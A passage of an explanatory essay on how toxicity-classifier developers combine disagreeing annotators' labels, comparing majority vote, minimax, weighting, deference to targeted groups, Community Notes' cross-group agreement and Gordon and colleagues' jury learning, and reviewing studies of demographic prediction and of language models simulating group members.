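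Majority vote is also harsher on minorities in labelling than in politics. The political scientist Robert Dahl described democratic policy as the result of bargaining between minorities. A small party can support a farm bill it doesn't care about in return for votes on a language law that matters to it. Annotators can't trade votes this way because they label comments one at a time, usually without knowing who else is voting. A group can't give up 50 comments that hardly matter to it in order to win five that do. A developer who wants A to get what it would have won by bargaining has to build that into the rule.

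### Four other rules on the same comments

The table shows how many of the 200 comments each group would lose under majority vote and three alternatives. A fourth alternative, discussed below, is to give a group a fixed number of extra votes.

| Rule | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 160 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Minimax | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| Follow A on 100 comments about A, otherwise the majority | 60 | 120 | 120 | 300 |
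| Remove only if all three groups agree | 120 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

Any decision on these comments contradicts at least one group, so no rule can produce fewer than 200 errors in total. Majority vote is the only rule that achieves that minimum, but group A bears 80% of the errors.

**Unequal weights.** Let each vote *vᵢ* be +1 for "toxic" and −1 for "not toxic", and give each voter a weight *wᵢ*. The comment comes down if Σ *wᵢvᵢ* is positive. This rule helps very little in the example. If a vote from A counts for less than two votes from the other groups, B and C together still outvote A, and the results stay the same. If it counts for more than two, A decides every case, and the errors become 0 for A and 180 each for B and C.

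Weights have a more gradual effect when members of the same group disagree. If 80% of A and 30% of each other group call a comment toxic, the overall share is 47% and the comment stays up. If A's votes count one and a half times, the share becomes 51% and the comment is removed. Weights are therefore most useful where A's opinion already has some support outside A. Software can let a developer set the weights for each decision, though the law may limit weighting by traits such as race or sex.

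Under the **minimax** rule, the site makes the decisions that keep the worst-served group's errors as low as possible. If it follows A on *x* of the 160 comments, A has 160 − *x* errors, while B and C have *x* + 20 each. The highest error count is lowest at *x* = 70, where every group has 90 errors. The rule resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which ranks societies by how well off their worst-off members are.

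Each error that minimax removes from A adds one to B and one to C, so the total rises by 70. The smaller the protected group, the more minimax raises the average user's errors, because it compares groups and ignores their size. If A made up only 1% of users and the rest were in B and C, minimax would still give everyone 90 errors, up from an average of about 21.

The rule also needs a list of groups. Suppose the list included a few dozen people who enjoy insults, and they alone wanted to keep 300 comments. Applying minimax to those comments would leave 150 of them up. Minimax can't determine which persistent minorities have a legitimate complaint, so whoever draws up the list has to decide.

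A site can also compromise between the lowest total and the lowest maximum by giving each further error more weight the more errors a group already has. For example, to minimise the sum of the squared error counts, the site would follow A on 40 of the 160 comments, and the groups would have 120, 60 and 60 errors. Philosophers call this approach prioritarian when it applies to welfare.

**Deference to the group targeted.** Under this rule, the site follows each group's labels on comments about that group. Suppose 100 of A's 160 comments are about A. If A decides those and the majority decides the rest, A has 60 errors and the others have 120 each. The total of 300 is the highest in the table, but it counts every error as equally bad. On each of the 100 comments, the site pleases one member of A and displeases two people in B and C. If a wrong decision is more than twice as bad for the member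 of A as for each of the others, by Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning the site does less harm by following A.

This also suggests which 70 comments should get A's label. Minimax alone doesn't determine which, because any 70 give the same error counts, so the site can choose them from the 100 that are about A.

**Agreement between groups.** The site removes a comment only if groups that usually differ all want it removed. The table assumes that A alone wants removal on 120 of its 160 comments, B and C want removal on the other 40, and B and C each want removal when they stand alone. All three groups never want the same comment removed, so all 200 stay up. A loses on the 120 comments it wanted removed, and B and C lose on 60 each.

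Disputed comments always stay up under this rule, which makes it attractive to a site that fears censorship. But the total of 240 errors is low only because comments stay up by default. If comments came down unless all three groups wanted to keep them, all 200 would be removed, with 80 errors for A and 140 each for B and C, a total of 360.

### Whether targets of abuse judge it better

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein give two reasons to listen to the group a comment may harm. Its members would be the people most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience. Being affected gives them a larger stake, which can justify deferring to them even if their judgement is no better than anyone else's. Their experience is a reason to defer only if it makes their judgement more accurate.

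Accuracy is easiest to defend where part of the question is factual. A word can be a slur that outsiders don't recognise, and a harmless-looking emoji can be a signal to start harassing someone. People who have seen them used this way know what they mean and what usually happens next. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgements than other annotators.

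But knowledge doesn't always make people stricter. The same paper cites work in which less experienced annotators were more likely to call something hate speech. Kumar and colleagues found that targets of abuse were stricter than other raters and witnesses were more lenient, and either group could be the better judge. A higher rating shows that a rater has a lower threshold. To call that threshold more accurate, a developer would need an independent measure, such as whether comments that targets flagged led to further harassment more often than comments they didn't flag.

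There are also objections to deference that would stand even if targets were excellent judges:

- The author of the comment has a stake too. If the site removes it, the author loses a say in the discussion, and perhaps an account.
- A comment can set two groups against each other, for instance by saying that one of them hurts the other. Both could then claim to be the target.
- Members of the group may disagree. Following its majority outvotes the rest of the group, who are just as affected.
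- Someone has to read the abuse in order to label it, and in a country that persecutes the group, it may be dangerous for members to identify themselves.

Deferring to the targeted group also fails for the comment about "a weirdo making memes online", which insults one person and no group. The site could ask the person insulted, but a classifier that acts on millions of comments can't do that, and that person may have a personal quarrel with the author.

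I think of these problems as reasons to limit deference to comments where the group's knowledge or stake is plain. ~~

### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Annotation pools often contain few members of the group that a comment targets, so a site may have to predict those members' labels in order to defer to them. In 2023 Fleisig and colleagues built a model to do this, using small language models of the time. One part identified the group a comment might harm. Another predicted how a particular annotator would rate the comment, given the annotator's demographic traits and answers to a short survey about life online. Together, the two parts estimated how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

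On Kumar and colleagues' data, which uses ratings from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. For individual members' ratings, the average error fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

An average error of 0.59 can easily move a comment across a threshold. The model also listed exactly the right target groups for only 58 of the 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand. The main test used ratings from members of whichever group the model had named, so the model could score well on a comment while predicting the opinions of the wrong people. With five annotators per comment, the "group's average" was often the opinion of one or two people. Fleisig and colleagues advise using such predictions to decide where to consult members of a community, not to replace them.

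Later work suggests that disagreement is harder to predict than it appeared from these gains. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of the dialect label each one as sexist or not. Classifiers made more errors on comments the annotators disagreed on. Training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments but did worse on unanimous ones. Neither this method nor a separate output for each annotator reliably identified which comments people would dispute. GPT-5.6 Terra, a far larger model, too often labelled religious advice about modesty as sexist, even when given the annotators' definition.

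Each of their panels had two men and one woman, so the majority label on a comment about women could go against the only woman, and she could never outvote the two men. Three people are too few to show what women in Egypt or Morocco think, but the arrangement is common.

### Acting only when opponents agree

X, formerly Twitter, uses a version of cross-group agreement to decide which corrections to show under misleading posts. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. A simple majority could let the larger political camp attach notes to whatever it disliked.

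It doesn't ask raters for their politics. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, explain, the system converts ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and fits a model that predicts the rating rater *r* gives to note *n*:

*η̂ᵣₙ* = *β*₀ + *βₙ* + *βᵣ* + *θₙθᵣ*.

Here *β*₀ is a general baseline and *βᵣ* is the rater's leniency. The product *θₙθᵣ* captures political alignment and is positive if the note and the rater lean the same way. The remaining term, *βₙ*, is the note's tendency to get good ratings from people of either leaning. X shows the notes with the highest *βₙ*.

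A simplified case shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose raters on one side have *θᵣ* = 1, raters on the other have *θᵣ* = −1, all are equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.4. The first side finds a partisan note helpful 90% of the time and the second side 10% of the time, which the model fits with *θₙ* = 0.4 and *βₙ* = 0.1. Both sides find a second note helpful 70% of the time, which gives *θₙ* = 0 and *βₙ* = 0.3. If four fifths of the raters come from the first side, the partisan note would win a vote with 74% approval to the second note's 70%, but the second note has the higher *βₙ*.

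Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes and found that the *θ* values matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. The notes that X displayed had support from both sides. But X displayed only 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters rejected another 2.81% and never reached a conclusion on the remaining 85%.

Around the 2024 American presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of notes about elections, compared with 14.7% of all notes. In Britain, France and Germany, the share for election notes was also lower, by between 2.7 and 4 percentage points. X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, which hardly anyone defends. Some election notes may have been bad, so polarisation may not account for all of the gaps.

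The share of human-written notes that X displays is no higher in more recent figures. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when X displayed 8.9% of human notes and 18.0% of notes by AI accounts. The 8.9% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11.97% because it includes notes arguing that a post is *not* misleading, which X doesn't intend to display. Without them, it would be about 11%. AI accounts can't write such notes, which explains a little of the gap between the human and AI rates.

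Many notes fail because too few people rate them. But R Street also describes a filter that holds back notes supported mostly by one side, even if most of their ratings are positive. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a post falsely claimed that an update of 24,000 votes contained none for a conservative candidate. It got 4.6 million views. According to DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, volunteers and AI accounts submitted more than 50 corrections, but none reached the required agreement, even though they had enough ratings.

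The question had a correct answer, but the rule still produced no correction. Requiring agreement lets each side block a true statement it doesn't like, and people can organise to do so. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note had already reached "helpful" status and lost it within about a day, though other ratings may have contributed.

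Cross-group agreement has a benefit that error counts don't measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies in which users trusted community notes more than warnings from expert fact-checkers, and shared posts less after seeing notes on them. People probably accept a correction more easily when their own side helped approve it.

The method is less suited to protecting small groups. It looks for agreement across the main divide in the ratings, which on X is political. If disabled users on the left and right all object to a note that everyone else likes, the note can still score well because their objection doesn't follow that divide. In the example, this kind of rule would help A only if the site specifically required A's agreement.

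### When majorities contradict each other

All these rules treat "toxic" as a single question. A written policy usually breaks it into several, and majority vote can then give inconsistent answers. Suppose a policy says that a comment is toxic if, and only if, it is aimed at a particular person and it demeans them. Three annotators apply this to the meme comment:

| | Aimed at a person? | Demeaning? | Toxic? |
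|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Annotator 3 | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Every annotator has followed the policy correctly, yet for each criterion, most say the comment meets it, and most also say the comment isn't toxic. The comment comes down if the developer collects labels for each criterion and combines them, but stays up if she asks only whether it is toxic.

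With a third criterion, majority votes on each criterion can even remove a comment that all three annotators think should stay. This happens when each annotator rejects a different criterion, so every criterion passes by two votes to one.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can happen in a court of three judges. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when a group judges two independent claims and their combination, no rule can at once handle every set of consistent opinions, always return a consistent result, and treat all voters and all claims alike. A developer can avoid the problem by deriving the verdict from the votes on the criteria, or by counting only the votes on the verdict. Either way, the design of the annotation form can determine what happens to the comment, even if no annotator's opinion changes.

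Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies only to choices among three or more options, so it doesn't explain why a classifier with yes-or-no labels can't satisfy everyone, though people sometimes cite it as the reason. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can accept every set of rankings, always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only people's views on that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. With only "toxic" and "not toxic", majority vote meets all these conditions. The counting proof that does cover yes-or-no labels is a separate result, less famous and much simpler.

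Arrow's theorem becomes relevant when a site can remove a comment, put it behind a warning or show it. Suppose group A prefers removal, then a warning, then showing it. Group B prefers a warning, then showing it, then removal. Group C prefers showing it, then removal, then a warning. Removal beats a warning, a warning beats showing the comment, and showing it beats removal, each by two groups to one, so no option beats both of the others. C's ranking is odd, however, because it puts the moderate option last. If every group ranks the options by their distance from its favourite on a scale of severity, such cycles can't occur, and the middle group's favourite beats both of the others. Groups may often rank the options this way when they disagree about how strictly to moderate a comment.

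Training a chatbot normally involves many possible answers. Annotators compare answers in pairs, and a model learns from these comparisons to score any answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard scoring method, under ideal conditions, ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority label, which turns the method into the Copeland rule. That rule ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

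## Jury learning, and whether a group has one view

A site has to know how a group's members would label a comment before it can give their labels extra weight or follow the group that the comment targets. Nobody has asked them about a comment posted a minute ago, so Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to predict their answers. The developer chooses a jury composition, such as six women and six men. Software fills the seats with people who labelled the training data, predicts how each would rate the new comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict.

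### From twelve seats to a verdict

A jury can be any size, but Gordon and colleagues mostly use twelve seats, as American courts do. A seat's description can be broad ("Black") or narrow ("Black LGBTQ+ woman"), or it can name one annotator. The description can only use traits that annotators reported when they labelled the data. Gordon and colleagues use Kumar and colleagues' dataset of 107,620 comments because its 17,280 annotators also answered questions about their race, gender, age, education and politics.

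The model that predicts the ratings combines a language model with a recommender system. The language model, BERTweet, converts a comment's text into a list of numbers. The recommender system learns a list of numbers for each annotator and another for each group, and combines them with the comment's numbers to predict a rating from 0 to 4.

A recommender system for films can usually draw on what other viewers thought of the same film. Here nobody has rated the new comment, so the model must rely on how the annotator rated comments with similar wording, and most annotators rated only 20 comments. The group numbers help fill the gaps with information from people who share the annotator's traits, and the annotator's own numbers record how that person differs from them.

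A verdict then takes four steps:

1. The model predicts a rating for every annotator in the dataset.
2. The software draws twelve people at random who match the seats, and averages their predicted ratings.
3. It repeats the draw until it has 100 juries.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages. If the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the verdict is "toxic".

Suppose there were only five juries, with averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The median is 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic, but the developer can see that two of the five juries would have judged it not toxic. Taking the median stops a few badly predicted jurors from changing the result. It doesn't help if the model is wrong about most of the jurors in the same direction.

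Averaging ratings can give a different verdict from counting votes. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and the verdict is "toxic", even though three quarters of the jury saw nothing wrong with it. Gordon and colleagues use a majority vote instead when the labels are yes or no.

Because the draws are random, the median is usually close to the average of the groups' mean predicted ratings, weighted by their seats. If one group's mean is 1.4 and another's is 0.7, a jury with six seats for each will give a verdict of about 1.05. A jury's composition therefore affects the verdict much as weighting each group's ratings would. Drawing 100 juries also shows how much the verdict depends on which members of each group the software draws.

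### Changing the jury

A jury's composition can vary with the topic. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women if the post contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". They also imagine a news-sharing network whose members reserve four seats for whichever group an article concerns. This approach defers to the targeted group, but it depends on identifying that group correctly. A post that mocks the #MeToo movement without using the hashtag would go to the default jury. Software that analyzes the whole comment can do better than a hashtag search, but the model Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built for this often failed to list exactly the right groups.

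A developer can also ask how different the jury would have to be for the verdict to change. Let *pₖ* be the number of seats that group *k* has now, *qₖ* the number it would have on the new jury, and *sₖ* the group's predicted rating. To reverse a verdict of "not toxic", the software looks for whole numbers *qₖ* that minimise

Σ (*pₖ* − *qₖ*)²,

provided that the seats still add up to twelve and the new average, Σ *qₖsₖ* / 12, is above 1.

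Suppose groups A, B and C have four seats each, and the predicted rating is 1.4 for A and 0.7 for B and C.

| Seats for A, B and C | Average rating | Verdict | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.93 | Not toxic | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.99 | Not toxic | 2 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 1.05 | Toxic | 6 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 1.05 | Toxic | 8 |

Moving one seat to A is not enough, but moving two is. Because the formula squares the changes, the software takes one seat from each of the other groups rather than two from one, giving A six seats and B and C three each. Someone whose comment stayed up or came down could learn from this how many seats the result depended on. But when the search works with groups, it gives each group a single predicted rating, as if all its members agreed.

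### How closely the predictions match people's ratings

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments it had not seen in training. They compared each predicted rating with the annotator's actual rating, and did the same for a standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for every annotator. The table gives the average size of the error on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Annotators | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
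|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier's error in predicting annotators' labels was 35% higher for Black annotators than for Asian ones. Jury learning reduced the difference to 5%.

Some improvement was inevitable, since a single rating can't match people who disagree. Part of the gain may also come from simply adjusting for how strict each annotator is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each annotator already made predictions far more accurate. They compared jury learning with the standard classifier but not with this simpler correction, so it is unclear how much their model learned about people beyond their strictness.

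Predictions for whole juries were more accurate, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. The dataset has no comments with twelve ratings, so the test used 550 juries of ten. The model's average error on the jury's mean rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. An error of 0.27 can still reverse the verdict on a comment whose true average is near 1.

### The juries that moderators chose

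Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to find out what jury compositions people would choose. Each moderator saw a set of sample comments and chose the race, gender and political affiliation of twelve jurors for an invented site called YourPlatform. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and left out the other two because those moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

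The moderators' juries differed greatly from the pool of annotators, which was 74% White. They had 2.9 times the pool's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized the groups attacked in the sample comments. A few chose groups based on how they expected those groups to vote.

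On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to concern divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The juries' composition may not account for all of these reversals. Gordon and colleagues compared the moderators' juries with the standard classifier, not with a jury that matched the original pool's make-up. Jury learning predicts ratings differently from the standard classifier even when the jurors are the same people, so some decisions would probably have changed anyway. Any change of model is most likely to flip decisions on comments near the threshold, which are often divisive too.

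The juries were simulated, and the site was hypothetical. The model predicted the verdicts from ratings by people who had worked alone and didn't know they would later be treated as jurors. They did not deliberate, so nobody could point out a detail that the others had missed.

### What a person's group reveals about their labels

Reserving six seats for women makes a difference only if women rate comments differently from other people in some consistent way. Even if they do on average, a particular woman may not, and assuming that she does is what social scientists call the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of white annotators, who may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, although many individual white annotators don't share that tendency.

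Gordon and colleagues measured how much group membership reveals by removing the annotators' identities from their model, leaving only the comment and the annotator's traits as inputs. The average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. Traits alone therefore provided less than a third of the total improvement over the standard classifier, and the rest required information about the individual.

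This test doesn't show whether traits add anything once a model already accounts for each individual. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues examined that question with a sample of the same data, covering 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a separate output for each annotator. A second version added a layer shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third version kept this layer but assigned annotators to groups at random.

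Using the real groups did not significantly improve on either alternative. For women, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on macro F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall and counts both labels equally. Groups may still differ, because a person's past labels already reflect any influence of their gender or age. The researchers also tested one trait at a time, on comments about many subjects, and gender might matter more for comments about women.

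In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, for tasks that included judging offensiveness and politeness. They gave it four traits of each annotator at once: age, gender, race and education. Including the four traits slightly improved predictions of how annotators already seen in training would label new texts. Including an arbitrary ID number for each annotator helped much more, and using the traits as well as the number brought no substantial further improvement. The traits made almost no difference when the annotator was new.

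The researchers found out why by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one. The model improved most on annotators with unique combinations. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. In jury learning, some of the traits-only model's modest gain may also have come from recognising individuals, because Gordon and colleagues tested it on people who were also in the training data.

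Demographics helped more in other studies. Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite pattern, with traits improving predictions of individual ratings and identification numbers making them worse than text alone. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts from what they had written about themselves. Demographic facts were the most useful kind of self-description, but five of the user's own comments on similar matters worked better. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared jury learning with a newer model that relies on annotators' demographics. The newer model did about as well on toxicity and clearly better on the safety of chatbot conversations. But that comparison averaged the predictions for each text,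 and a model can predict an average well while being wrong about many of the individual annotators.

A jury's composition can matter even if traits reveal little about any one person, because the jury's vote depends on group averages. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call a comment toxic, and that the groups are equally large. Guessing a person's label from their group would be right 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. Two members of A would disagree 48% of the time, and a member of A would disagree with a member of B 52% of the time, so disagreement is almost as common within A as between the groups. Yet if the jurors vote, a jury drawn entirely from A will usually remove the comment, while one drawn entirely from B will usually leave it up.

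So most of A's members can agree on a label without A having a view in any stronger sense. In the proof that no classifier can satisfy two groups, each group had one label per comment, and here that label would be wrong for 40% of A's members. A site that follows A on this comment satisfies 60% of A and 40% of B, which favours A much less than the jury's composition suggests.

### Disagreement inside the targeted group

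In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) examined whether members of a targeted group agree about slurs that some of them have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. They chose 100 posts containing each of three slurs, used against Black people, gay people and women. Six to nine members of the relevant community labelled each set, 21 people in all.

Agreement was low on every question. Across all questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Annotators agreed most about whether a post was derogatory, but alpha for that question was still at most 0.33. They came from professional networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI, so they probably had more in common with each other than most members of these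 communities do.

Some of this disagreement could be resolved. The annotators had no training and saw only the text. Two of them read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the words to mean dogs or cigarettes. With so few annotators and no comparison group of outsiders, the study can't show how divided these communities are, or whether they are more divided than other people. Chance and colleagues say they did not seek a representative sample.

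The interviews with seven of the annotators give a better idea of why members differ. One trans interviewee didn't regard the slur against gay people as theirs to reclaim, because they associated its reclaimed use with gay men who are not trans. An "LGBTQ+" jury seat could go to this person or to one of those men, and their reasons for a label might have little in common. Other interviewees grew up outside the United States, where they heard different slurs or heard the same ones only as attacks.

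Annotators also changed their answers depending on who they imagined had written the post. For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed someone else. Perspective's scores don't measure that share, so the comparison is rough. But the gaps suggest a problem for any model that predicts a juror's label from text alone, since the same juror may label the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them.

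### Language models in place of group members

If a dataset has too few annotators from a group, a developer may want to ask a language model to answer as a member of that group. A prompt such as "judge this as a Black woman would" costs almost nothing to run, and it can describe people whom no survey has reached. However, the model's answer may not reflect any particular person's judgment, whereas a jury learning model starts from labels that particular people gave.

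*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model can misrepresent a group when it answers in place of the group's members. A model misportrays a group if its answers resemble outsiders' imitations of the group more than the members' own answers. This can happen because people seldom state their identity when they write online, so many passages that mention a group come from outsiders. A model flattens a group if its answers vary less than the members' answers do, which training encourages by rewarding the most likely text.

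Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants, covering 16 identities. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 replied that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, which is what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would say. This kind of misportrayal was common in questions about people's experiences and opinions. The researchers did not find it in labelling tasks such as rating toxicity, because neither the participants' identities nor those in the prompts changed the answers much.

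Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, did find a problem with labels, using newer models and a more sensitive measure. They gave 23 models a text and a description of an annotator, and read off the probability that the model assigned to each of five ratings. They then compared these probabilities with the ratings that real members of the group had given. Their measure was the earth mover's distance (EMD), which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of ratings into the other. They convert it to a score,

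*s* = 1 − EMD/4,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two sets lie at opposite ends of the scale.

One of their examples shows why they didn't simply compare averages. Four men and four women gave the same average rating to a profane comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. The men all chose the second or third of the five options, while two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle option and one chose "very offensive". When Llama 70B had to answer as a woman, it put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top two ratings, even though one of the four women had chosen "very offensive".

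With no description of the annotator, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a description helped nearly all the base models, which are trained only to continue text, but not the average instruction-tuned model, which is also trained to follow requests. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its score for Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one more step in the wrong direction. The score fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, and by 0.087 for Black women.

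The table compares real differences between groups with the changes the descriptions produced in instruction-tuned models. Ratings run from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive).

| Group | Group's average rating minus everyone's | Change in the models' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

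Women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else, but the models' ratings became noticeably stricter when they were asked to answer as women. For Black annotators, the models' ratings shifted in the right direction but about 50% too far. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions trigger a stereotype of groups that take offence easily. The descriptions often improved the match on politeness, but mainly because the models had been rating emails as too impolite for every group, so any increase in the ratings helped.

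The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, and none is among today's leading systems. Larger models matched people better overall but were no better at using the descriptions, so size alone may not solve the problem.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They asked models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than having a model play one woman. At least 50 members of the group in question had rated each of the 120 comments. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The models also did better than individual people who guessed on behalf of a group, including its own members.

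This is less impressive than it may seem, because a few labels give a poor estimate of a group's view. If a share *p* of women find a comment toxic, the average of *k* labels has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. For a comment that 60% of women find toxic, the average of five labels is typically off by about 22 percentage points, and the average of three by about 28. A model with errors that large could easily get the majority view wrong. But many datasets have fewer than three labels per comment from any minority group, so the model's estimate may still be the best available.

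The two findings are compatible. Most groups' averages are similar, so a model that is good at judging how toxic people in general find a comment can estimate a group's average fairly well. When Amin and colleagues isolated sensitivity to the differences between groups, human annotators still did better in some conditions. A jury's composition is meant to account for those differences. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse on small or intersectional groups, because there is less text about them to learn from, and they would keep people involved wherever the participation of those affected matters in itself.

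### What modelling individuals leaves unsolved

Gordon and colleagues anticipated the criticism that jury learning treats groups as if their members all agreed, and they respond that the model predicts individuals' labels. The interface shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group, and how often a different draw from the same groups would have changed the verdict. It also does not allow a jury composition if the dataset has too few people to fill the seats.

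The evidence supports them on the main point, since knowing the individual improves predictions far more than knowing the group. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found the same for a related task, in which 23 trained annotators decided whether tweets expressed moral values such as fairness or loyalty. A standard classifier had a macro F1 of 62.6. Recording each annotator's general leaning towards certain labels raised it to 66.8, and a richer description of each annotator raised it to 72.8. So about two fifths of the gain came from simple leanings, and the rest from how people responded to particular texts. But these annotators had labelled an average of about 5,000 tweets each, while most of the jurors in Kumar and colleagues' data had rated 20 comments.

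People with unusual opinions are still harder to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' labels. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others who had labelled the same text. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared rating range. On a scale from 0 to 4, that adds 0.4 to the squared error, which raises a typical error of 0.8 to about 1.0. The amount of data an annotator had provided made no significant difference.

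Careless annotators may explain part of this pattern, since they disagree with everyone and no algorithm could predict their labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues report a correlation and did not test jury learning. Still, if the pattern holds for sincere dissenters, the model will be least reliable about the people whose views a majority vote already excludes. Gordon and colleagues' nearly equal errors for Black and White annotators don't rule this out, because each figure is an average over a whole group, most of whose members may hold fairly common opinions.

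Small groups pose another problem. In Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues' sample of 5,002 annotators, 23 were non-binary, and the models' scores for them varied widely from one test to the next. The moderators wanted many more non-binary jurors than the pool contained. The researchers also had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seats because too few annotators had the requested combinations of traits. If a composition gives a small group two seats, the same few people will fill them in every jury, and their personal habits will look like the group's view. Drawing 100 juries can't reveal this, because every draw uses the same few people.

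Predicting each annotator's label also doesn't protect a minority within a group. Suppose a quarter of the Black annotators accept a reclaimed slur and the rest object to it. A jury with six Black members will usually include one or two who accept it, and the average will go against them. The interface shows the developer that they dissented, but the site still removes the post. If the same people are outvoted on every such post, they are a persistent minority within the group that the jury's composition was supposed to represent.

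The jurors are the people who labelled the data, who are usually not the site's own users. A model trained on labels from 1,774 Black crowd workers has no specific information about the Black members of a gardening forum, and the results for new annotators suggest that adding a list of those members' traits would not help much. The site would have to ask some of its members to label comments.

Once it had those labels, it could choose jurors by how they judge comments instead of by who they are. Gordon and colleagues suggest that future work could find such "voices" in a dataset automatically. A jury might then reserve four seats for people who tolerate swearing but object to ridicule. That would predict votes better than reserving four seats for women, but a woman would find it harder to tell whether anyone like her had a seat.

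## Whether the choice should be stated openly

A developer who gives women six of the twelve jury seats has to enter that number, so she can show others what she chose. A classifier trained on majority labels also favours somebody, but its developer never specifies whom, so she has no such choice to show and may never learn whose labels the classifier follows.

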